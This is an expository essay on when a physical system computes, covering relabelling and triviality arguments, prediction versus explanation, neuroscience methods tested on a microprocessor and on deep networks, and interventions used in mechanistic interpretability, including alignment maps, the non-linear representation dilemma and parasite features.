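Under the first reading the circuit is an AND-gate, and under the second it is an OR-gate. The two readings draw the line between 0 and 1 at the same voltage and only swap the labels 0 and 1, unlike the two readings of Shagrir's device, which draw the line at different voltages. Both readings of the circuit give exactly the same predictions of its voltages, including for new inputs and after interventions, so no experiment on the circuit could favour either.

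Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, takes the point further with a device that has a knob, a switch and a pointer. Each has two positions, and the pointer moves to its second position for only one combination of knob and switch. If we can choose separately which position of each part counts as true, there are eight labellings, and each makes the device a different logic gate. The eight gates include AND, OR, NAND and NOR.

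Stoica argues that the same freedom extends to whole computers. For example, we usually read the states of a two-bit counter as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we read them as 1, 2, 3 and 0 instead, the counter still adds one at each tick and goes back to 0 after 3. The transition table stays the same, so the counter's behaviour doesn't determine which number it holds. Stoica claims to prove that, under general conditions, a computer working on one input also carries out the computation for every other input under other labellings. He wrote a program that extracts those other results from a single one. He concludes that a computer can't think unambiguously of a number. Since he thinks human minds can, he also concludes that they are not computations.

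His examples are less worrying than they first seem, because many of the readings share one structure. Stoica's own definitions make this precise. Let *F* be the rule by which one system changes state, *F*′ the rule for another, and α a relabelling that we can reverse. The two systems are *isomorphic* if, for every state *s*,

*F*′(α(*s*)) = α(*F*(*s*))

Relabelling a state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and relabelling afterwards. Forecasts of the pointer rule out eight of the sixteen possible two-input gates. In each of the remaining eight, one combination of inputs gives one output and the other three combinations give the other output. No relabelling can turn the device into an XOR-gate, whose output is true when exactly one input is true, because two of an XOR-gate's input combinations give one output and two give the other.

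The shared structure can also explain why both readings of a circuit work. Stoica mentions that a processor's adding circuits also subtract if we read one of the numbers in a code called two's complement. In four bits, 0101 plus 1101 gives 0010 once we drop the digit that doesn't fit. We can read this as 5 + 13, which is 18 and wraps round past 16 to 2, or as 5 − 3 = 2. On a sixteen-hour clock, going forward thirteen hours and going back three end at the same hour. Rosas and colleagues similarly count two processes as one computation if each is a relabelled copy of the other.

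Anyone who accepts this reply also accepts that prediction identifies only the structure. Prediction can show that a circuit is either an AND gate or an OR gate, but determining which requires other information, such as how people use the circuit or what its voltages represent.

Stoica's claim about every other input is more open to challenge. The counter has a simple relabelling because all its states play the same role, but most programs lack this symmetry. A decoder that turned a chess program's reply to one position into its reply to another would almost certainly have to compute the second reply itself, which the limits on mappings forbid.

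### One run, two sequences

The appeal to shared structure fails when two descriptions group a system's states differently. In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) apply Putnam's construction to an object that passes through eight states. One grouping gives the sequence 10101010 and another gives 11110000, and swapping the names 1 and 0 can't turn one sequence into the other.

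Hemmo and Shenker's *multiple-computations theorem* is weaker than Putnam's conclusion that everything computes everything. It states that a system complex enough to compute can carry out more than one computation in a single run, even if we add restrictions on mappings. They regard this as uncontroversial and trace it to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that connects the behaviour of particles with properties such as temperature. An exact physical state has infinitely many partial descriptions, each of which groups it with different states. Gases follow simple laws under some of these groupings, and people notice the ones that their senses and instruments respond to. Hemmo and Shenker think that other groupings may have regularities nobody has noticed, and that all groupings are equally real in physics.

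Hemmo and Shenker's two groupings, like the rock's, give no predictions after the run ends, but a three-bit counter produces both sequences repeatedly. Suppose the counter goes from 0 to 7 and starts again, and that a low voltage represents 1.

| What someone records | Eight ticks | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wire | 10101010 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Middle wire | 11001100 | 4 | 2 bits |
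| Left wire | 11110000 | 8 | 3 bits |
| All three wires | All eight combinations in turn | 8 | 3 bits |

We can specify each of these mappings in advance in a few words, and each predicts perfectly as long as the counter works. So even if we require both accurate prediction and a short mapping, the device still implements several computations. These computations are compatible, because the machines for the right and middle wires are simplified versions of the machine for all three. We can derive the simpler descriptions from the full one, which is a good reason to treat the full one as basic. An engineer can say that the device counts to eight and, as part of this, alternates between two states.

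Hemmo and Shenker want more than compatibility because they are concerned with the theory that the mind is a computation in the brain. If one brain carries out several computations, each enough for a mind, the theory has to explain why a person seems to have only one mind. One suggestion is that the brain's surroundings select the right computation, as a keyboard and screen seem to do for a laptop. Hemmo and Shenker reply that this starts a regress, because the surroundings are also physical and have just as many partial descriptions, so something further would have to select among those.

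Their own solution is to identify each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state. The observer's physics then determines which grouping matters to that observer. The drawback is that physically different kinds of systems, such as brains and silicon chips, can't have the same kind of mental state.

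## If a computation predicts a system, does the system compute it?

Astronomers use computer programs to predict where the planets will be. A simple one might store the position *x* and velocity *v* of Mars. For every hour it simulates, it works out the acceleration *a* due to the gravity of the Sun and the other planets, and then updates both numbers:

new *v* = old *v* + *a* × 1 hour

new *x* = old *x* + new *v* × 1 hour

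This program does well on nearly all the tests described so far. Its mapping is short, since it only has to turn distances and speeds into numbers, and anyone can write it down without knowing where Mars will go next. The program also works after an intervention, because if an asteroid knocked Mars off course, an astronomer could enter the new velocity and keep predicting. Weather programs do much the same for storms, though less accurately. But most people don't think that Mars computes its orbit or that a storm computes its path, so the predictive criterion seems too broad.

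### Modelling a system and explaining it as a computer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes computational modelling, in which a program simulates how a system changes, from the claim that the system itself computes. A computer can model rivers and ecosystems, but it doesn't follow that they are computers. By contrast, explaining a calculator as a computer means claiming that it shows 12 because it has gone through the steps of an addition.

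Searle applies this distinction to brains. According to Church's thesis, a digital computer can simulate anything that people can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. If they can describe the brain that precisely, a computer can simulate it. But the same is true of the weather, so successfully simulating the brain wouldn't show that it is a computer.

Dennett (1978), discussing whether anyone could write a program that feels pain, warned against the opposite mistake of expecting a simulation to have the properties of what it simulates. Meteorologists might simulate a hurricane well, but nobody would expect to get wet standing next to the simulation. Dennett compared that expectation to confusing a word with the thing it names.

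Some simulations, however, do the same job as the original. A simulated calculator gives real sums because, on Piccinini's account, the rule it follows doesn't depend on what the digits are made of. Fuentes repeats Piccinini's contrasting example of a mousetrap in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*. A mousetrap can use a spring or a laser detector that drops a cage, but it has to act on a mouse, so a simulated mousetrap can't catch one. Storms are like mousetraps in this respect, because they have to move air and water.

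### Letting planets in or keeping them out

A supporter of the predictive criterion could accept that planets compute, as limited pancomputationalists do. Some physicists go further and treat the whole universe as a computer. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the one in the Game of Life. Every physical quantity would then have to be discrete at the smallest scale, but the Stanford entry points out that there is no direct evidence for this.

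Anyone who accepts that storms and planets compute must also accept that each runs many computations. A forecaster could divide a storm into ten-kilometre or five-kilometre cells and update them every minute or every ten minutes. Each choice gives a different program, and if they all predict well, the storm runs all of them at once.

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, object to a similar move in cognitive science. Two philosophers had suggested that if minds turned out not to behave like computers as we now define them, we could change the definition of "computer" to fit the evidence. Chemero and Silberstein reply that this would make it true by definition that minds compute, when experiments should be able to show that they don't.

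Another reply is to require the system to have a function. Fuentes uses Piccinini's definition, in which a part's function is something it does that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and produces electrical signals, but only the pumping helps the organism survive, so only the pumping is its function. Planets have no function in this sense, so they don't compute.

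An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, shows why a condition of this kind is attractive. If the orrery is accurate, a person can predict the planets from the orrery or the orrery from the planets equally well, but only the orrery has the function of providing answers.

If we required use instead of function, planets would sometimes count as computing systems again. Surveyors once told the time from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, so those moons may have been part of a computing system while people were using them. Requiring a function is not a perfect test either. Fuentes reports Corey Maley's objection that a cylinder lock might count as a computer because it has a function and responds only to the pattern of a key's teeth, but thinks the mechanistic account can answer it.

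Someone could require a system to match the steps of a computation as well as its results. Fuentes, for instance, holds that every sub-process in a computational explanation must match a sub-process in the system. Mars doesn't match the astronomer's program in this way. The program updates the velocity and then the position, but Mars's velocity and position change together. To multiply *a* by one hour, the computer carries digits from one column to the next, and nothing in Mars corresponds to carrying. Mars also moves continuously, so the predictions improve if the astronomer shortens the steps to one minute.

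But requiring the steps to match doesn't exclude every computation. Suppose a computation has a single step, which turns the state of Mars at one o'clock into its state at two o'clock. Mars is in the right state at both times, so it matches. An analogue computer could also represent the planet's position by a continuously changing voltage, and the two would then match at every moment. Requiring the steps to match helps to determine which algorithm a system runs, but anyone who wants to deny that planets compute at all still needs something like a condition about the system's function.

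### Is accurate prediction enough for an explanation?

Philosophers of science once treated explanation and prediction as nearly the same thing. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and earlier conditions. Someone who explains a cannonball's path by deducing it from Newton's laws could have used the same deduction to predict it. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), recounts how critics discredited this "symmetry thesis" over the next two decades. In a standard counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim's theory, a falling barometer lets us predict rain but doesn't explain it.

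Chemero and Silberstein take a more demanding view, on which a model is sufficient as an explanation if it accurately describes what happens and also predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. The barometer fails this test, because pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain.

One of their examples is an experiment by Olivier Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat opposite each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. With their eyes closed, they moved out of step. When they opened their eyes, they spontaneously fell into step, and when they closed them again, they drifted out of step. A model can predict these changes from whether the subjects' eyes are open, as its single parameter, without having to include retinas, nerves or muscles.

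Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, think that a model that predicts a system may only redescribe what happens. On their view, a model explains something only if its variables plausibly correspond to components or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical relations between the variables to causal relations between those components.

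They discuss a model of how one person moves two fingers at once, which Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. Let φ be the difference in timing between the fingers, which is 0 when they move together and π when they alternate. In its simplest form, the model is

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. At both 0 and π the right-hand side is zero, so a person can in principle keep up either pattern. Small disturbances always die away near 0, but near π they die away only if *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. In the model, *b* shrinks relative to *a* as the person speeds up. Someone who starts with alternating fingers and moves faster and faster should therefore suddenly switch to moving them together, and this is what people do. But neither *a* nor *b* stands for any particular muscle or nerve, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation describes the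 switch without explaining it.

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives two simpler examples. Ptolemy's models trace the planets' paths through the night sky but don't explain them, and a machine made of Tinkertoys can play noughts and crosses, but nobody thinks its gears explain how people play. Chemero and Silberstein could agree about both, because Ptolemy's models wouldn't predict how a planet would move if it had a different neighbour, and nobody could predict from the machine's gears how a tired or distracted person would play.

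Other critics have defended explanations that leave mechanisms out. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a model that she thinks explains without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. She treats it as a *minimal model*, which leaves out the details that make no difference to a behaviour and so explains why systems that differ in those details behave alike. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that computational explanation in neuroscience is distinct from mechanistic explanation. Egan adds that we can explain a mental capacity without knowing the neural mechanism, by identifying the mathematical function that the brain computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising the capacity in a normal environment.

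The dispute matters less for claims about algorithms. The claim that a brain adds by carrying digits is a claim about its internal parts, so it has to meet something close to Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Chemero and Silberstein also accept that mechanistic and dynamical explanations can both be right about the same system, because they answer different questions.

Douglas instead thinks of explanations as tools that help people work out new predictions, which then test the explanations. An explanation doesn't have to have predicted the event it explains. Even failed predictions can be informative if the theory is detailed enough, as Newton's was. Its prediction of Uranus's path failed because astronomers had left Neptune out of their starting assumptions, and its prediction of Mercury's path failed because of a fault in Newton's laws.

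By contrast, Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots gives a cause but leads to no successful predictions, and Douglas regards such explanations as unscientific. A mapping that someone draws up after a rock has changed also leads to no successful predictions. Douglas counts a claim as a prediction if the person making it doesn't yet know the answer, even if the event is in the past. Following Peter Lipton, she gives such predictions extra weight because the scientist can't have adjusted the theory to fit the result.

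### A microprocessor as an experimental animal

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods reveal how a brain computes, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the same methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a nearly identical version of which powered an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as if it were an animal's behaviour.

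Neuroscientists often study *lesions*, or damage to one part of a brain, to find out what that part is for. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some of the games but not others. Some of these do something simple, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happened to need while starting up. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might mistake them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

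| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing single transistors | Which transistors each game needs | What those transistors do |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that track brightness closely | The transistors shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Testing whether one region's past activity improves forecasts of another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers (small memory stores) on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
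| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | The chip's clock, and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The third method, *Granger causality*, is a test of prediction. It also suggested that two parts of the circuit that decodes instructions were communicating during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently. So one region's activity can help predict another's without influencing it.

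None of the methods revealed what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording admit that their tests were narrow, since they recorded only the games starting up. Removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition.

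The simulator can predict every transistor's activity perfectly, even after someone removes a part, so it passes very strong predictive tests. But a person could run it for years without noticing that the chip contains an adder. Jonas and Kording think that a hypothesis about the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once somebody had thought of it. Thinking of it is hard because the number of possible models is enormous. The predictive criterion can help a researcher check whether a set of transistors is an adder, but it doesn't help them find which set to check.

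### Neural networks that predict brain activity

The best-known attempts to predict brain activity with a computational model use *deep neural networks*, which have many layers of simple units and learn to classify photographs from examples. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and a monkey, and record from neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They use linear regression to predict each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. The Brain-Score benchmark combines such results with tests of behaviour to rank networks by their similarity to the brain.

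Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that high scores are poor evidence that a network works like a brain. They borrow Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict a mechanical clock although the two have quite different mechanisms.

Networks often reach the right answer in ways that people don't. In one experiment, Malhotra and colleagues altered photographs so that the position or colour of a single pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, correlated with the category of the object. The networks learned to classify the pictures by the pixels and ignored the objects, even when a person could barely see the pixel.

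Marin Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network that relied on such a shortcut could still resemble a brain. They used *representational similarity analysis*, which compares the distances between responses to different pictures instead of predicting neurons directly. If a monkey's neurons respond similarly to two cars and very differently to a car and an apple, a similar network should do the same. They added small patches to pictures and trained a network to classify the pictures. When they placed the patches so that the distances between them reflected the distances between the monkeys' responses, the network scored about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. Regression scores also rose sharply when the pictures contained the patches.

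Bowers and colleagues list several other problems with the scores:

- Even untrained networks, which can't identify any pictures, often predict brain activity fairly well.
- One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from an early visual area, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another set, which put it outside the top 110.
- The scores for inferotemporal cortex came from only three monkeys, which saw two very similar sets of pictures.

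They recommend controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. For example, when a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people usually see a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. This result shows that those networks rely more on texture than on shape, which an average score over thousands of ordinary pictures would not show.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) replied, in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, that some newer networks already rely on shape much as people do. They also think a good model should both explain and predict, without sacrificing one for the other. But Linsley and Serre (2023) found, in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, that as networks grew larger and more accurate, their strategies became less like people's. They recommended changing both the training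 data and the learning algorithms. These findings are compatible, because a network can favour shape and still differ from people in other ways. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended the networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study many abilities together, instead of building a separate model for each experiment.

Part of the disagreement is about the mapping from network to brain. A regression can combine hundreds of units to predict one neuron, and Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that networks whose activity varies in more independent ways predict neurons better, whatever their design. A high score may therefore partly reflect how many independent signals the regression could combine. Researchers have usually allowed only linear mappings, as many do when looking for algorithms in artificial networks.

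Anna Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2022 that the distinction between linear and nonlinear mappings is too crude. They recommended choosing a mapping that suits the study's purpose and reporting how complex it is. An engineer designing a brain implant might accept any mapping that predicts accurately. But a very flexible mapping is less suitable for showing that a network and a brain area compute in the same way, because the mapping could do much of the computing itself.

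In 2025 Imran Thobani and colleagues proposed using the differences between animals to limit which mappings are allowed. The neurons of two mice don't match one to one, so even predicting one mouse's responses from another's requires a mapping. The team looks for the strictest class of mappings that still makes such predictions accurate, then uses only that class to compare a network with a brain. They also map in both directions, so a network scores lower if much of its activity has no counterpart in the brain. In tests on mice and people, these mappings predicted responses accurately while still distinguishing one brain area from another.

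This standard sets a less arbitrary limit than requiring linearity, but it doesn't remove misleading clues from the pictures. If all the cars in a set of photographs are shiny, a network that detects shine and a brain that recognises cars could still respond alike. To tell them apart, someone would have to show both of them a muddy car.

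## Do intervention tests show which algorithm a neural network runs?

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial neural network exactly, repeat a run as often as they like, and set any unit to any value. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that uses this access to find out how networks work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at translating them into algorithms people can understand.

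Researchers often test a proposed mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's by changing something inside the network, making the matching change in the algorithm, and checking that both give the same output. This is more demanding than predicting a neuron's response to a photograph, because the network has to match the algorithm even in states it would never reach by itself. But researchers still need the mapping to determine which changes match, and they usually train it on examples.

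### Two pairs of pictures

Suppose someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say "yes" if the two items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two diamonds and two smiles get a "yes". A diamond and a square with a smile and a frown also get a "yes". Two diamonds with a smile and a frown get a "no". The psychologist David Premack introduced this kind of task in 1983. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it, but only with some help from symbols.

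In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the task to explain what it takes for a network to run an algorithm. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 (whether the shapes match) and B2 (whether the faces match), and outputs "yes" if they are equal.

A small network, simplified from one of their examples, can do this. Let *x*₁ to *x*₄ be the four pictures, with 1 for a diamond or a smile and 0 for a square or a frown. The first layer has four units:

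*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)  *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the shapes match, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The same goes for the faces and the other two units. Later units then calculate

*y* = |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)|

and an output of 0 means "yes". The mapping is therefore simple: B1 is "same" when *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, and B2 is "same" when *h*₃ and *h*₄ are equal.

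A researcher can test the mapping with an *interchange intervention*. She runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. She then runs it on the base again, but replaces *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from the source run.

| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Network's output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: diamond, diamond, frown, smile | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (no) | Same, different: no |
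| Source: diamond, square, frown, frown | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (no) | Different, same: no |
| Base with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | Different, different: yes |

The network's output was "no" for both inputs, but the algorithm correctly predicts that it will be "yes" after the swap. There are 16 possible inputs, so the researcher could test 256 combinations of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2, and this network passes all 512 tests.

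*Causal abstraction* is the general form of this relation. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and τ the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's. For each allowed intervention *i* on the network, let ω(*i*) be the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for all these interventions,

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This condition is the commuting square of Horsman and colleagues with interventions added. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers also require each one to have a separate group of units, as B1 has *h*₁ and *h*₂.

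### Variables that no single unit holds

Trained networks are rarely this simple, and a variable may depend on many units that also have other functions. Suppose the variable is the sum of two units, which hold 3 and 1. Replacing one unit's value with its value from another input would transfer only part of the variable's value. But a researcher can describe the two units by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. If the sum is 10 for the other input, she replaces the 4 with 10, keeps the 2, and converts back, so the units now hold 6 and 4.

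The rule for re-describing the units is called an alignment map. It must be invertible so that the researcher can turn the altered description back into activations and let the network continue from there. Taking the sum and difference of the two units rotates their graph by 45 degrees and changes its scale.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to find such maps automatically:

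1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary alignment map.
3. Swap the chosen coordinates between many pairs of inputs, and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's.
4. Adjust the map, but not the network, to make the outputs agree more often.
5. Score the finished map on pairs of inputs that were not used to fit it.

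The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50%.

Geiger's team trained a network on the same/different task and looked for the algorithm that uses the variables B1 and B2. They couldn't find it by matching the variables to groups of individual units, but they did find it after rotating a layer's activations. Most later studies have also used rotations or other linear maps, relying on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store variables along directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

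### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if researchers drop that restriction. If the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
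- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that give a variable a value it could take on some input, which are the ones researchers normally test. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. If no input produces the new combination of coordinates, the map can send it to any unused activations, including ones from which the rest of the network will produce the output that the algorithm requires.

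Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. Constructing the map requires perfect information about the network and the algorithm, much as Putnam had to know the rock's full sequence of states before he could label them. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. Chalmers and others had tried to block those arguments by requiring a physical system to have separate parts and satisfy the right counterfactuals, but the theorem still applies when an algorithm has several variables and researchers can intervene on each.

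The fifth condition limits the theorem to networks that give the right answers. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what happens with networks that don't, and to see whether anyone could find such maps in practice.

### Untrained networks that passed the test

The experiments used three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the units as they are, one that can rotate or reflect them, and a nonlinear map that is a neural network. Adding layers or units to that network makes the map more flexible.

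One experiment used a version of the same/different task in which each picture is a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and, after training, answered more than 99% of cases correctly. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with B1 and B2 fell sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the network stores those variables. The most flexible map also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

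The team then studied *indirect object identification*, a task for language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. If a researcher replaces this variable with its value from an ABAB sentence, the model should name Kristi.

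The models came from the Pythia family, which has published copies saved at many points during training. The largest one tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. But an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, and nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with them too, although less accurately after training than before. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained large model, and their IIA rose roughly as that model got better at the task.

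Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out data. Each map was fixed before the test and correctly predicted the results of new interventions on new sentences, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers to the swaps used to fit it. If such predictions were enough to show that a model runs an algorithm, an untrained model with random weights would run one for finding indirect objects. Accurate prediction on one kind of data therefore didn't exclude a spurious mapping. The fitting and test sentences used the same names, however, and when the team tested on new names, the alignment failed for the untrained model but held for the trained one.

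The way researchers intervene helps explain this result. An engineer can find a wire in a two-bit counter and force it low without knowing which voltage represents 0 and which represents 1. But in an alignment search, the map determines which combination of activations to change and what to change it to. A flexible map can therefore perform much of the algorithm's computation during the intervention.

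Held-out data ruled out one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers into its only intermediate variable and works out the rest in one step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on held-out data for this algorithm. When fitted to 1,000 examples, a nonlinear map reached more than 99% IIA on those examples, but when fitted to 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55% even on the data used to fit it. If the theorem's conditions hold, a suitable map exists, but the maps in the experiment were probably too small to express it. Limiting the map's size can therefore exclude some algorithms that an unlimited map would allow.

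### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of lists, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm, "and, then or", checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then whether either result is true. Another, "or, then and", checks whether the first or last pair matches, then whether the middle pair also matches. The team trained one network to store the intermediate values of "and, then or" in its second layer, and another to store those of "or, then and".

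| Algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for the other algorithm, linear map | IIA for either algorithm, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And, then or | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Or, then and | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the nonlinear maps couldn't distinguish them. But the team had trained these networks to store the variables in particular units, where a linear map could easily find them.

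Networks not trained this way may store some variables nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. A linear map can't separate these variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but a method that allows only linear maps would probably miss one.

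Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They may overlook an algorithm that the network runs if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map lets them find algorithms that it doesn't run. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a higher IIA. Researchers had a similar argument, also never resolved, about *probes*, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn to compute the variable on its own.

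### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to anything later in the network, so it can't affect what the model writes. A linear map can still make it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

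In the example, let *n* be the value along the direction that controls the verb. The network outputs "is" when *n* is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0. Let *g* be the value of the added unit, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −0.5 for each. The alignment map describes *g* and *n* by their sum, *n* + *g*, and their difference, *n* − *g*.

| | *g* | *n* | *n* + *g* | *n* − *g* | Verb |
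|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base with *n* + *g* from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap moves *n* from −0.5 to 0.5, although *n* was the same for both subjects. The map transferred the information to *n* from *g*, which the model never uses. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs form sufficiently separate clusters, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

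They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, through a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear function to just two coordinates, the subject's gender could control whether the verb was singular or plural. This case is harmless because no researcher would propose that gender determines verb number in English.

A case involving addition is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units column to the tens column. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that a language model might have a variable for the carried one. If it does, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Researchers couldn't find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but they could using the slightly more flexible map.

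Sutter and colleagues then examined the two coordinates that the map had found. One diagonal separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the diagonal at right angles to it changed the answer. The corresponding directions lined up for agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, which they treat as a faithful feature. Removing the two carry coordinates lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly seems to depend on them. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The team could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, and such changes play no part in carrying a one.

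### An argument about illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in a 2024 paper, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. Their version combines two directions, one that has no effect on the output and a *dormant* one that could change the output but normally stays inactive. A swap along the combined direction activates the dormant pathway and produces the expected answer. They argued that such an intervention misrepresents how the network normally works.

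Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't faulty just because it changes something that later layers don't use. Suppose two units both encode whether a pair of shapes matches, but later layers use only one of them. A map that swaps both units includes one that has no effect, but it still locates the variable correctly. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.

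This objection applies only partly to parasite features. The direction that distinguishes the inputs may have real effects elsewhere in the network, and the steering direction may be active in normal use. Sutter and colleagues object to the connection between the two, because the model processes them independently. They admit that independence is hard to define for a neural network. It is clear enough for gender and verb number, but whether two directions are independent will often be part of what researchers are trying to find out.

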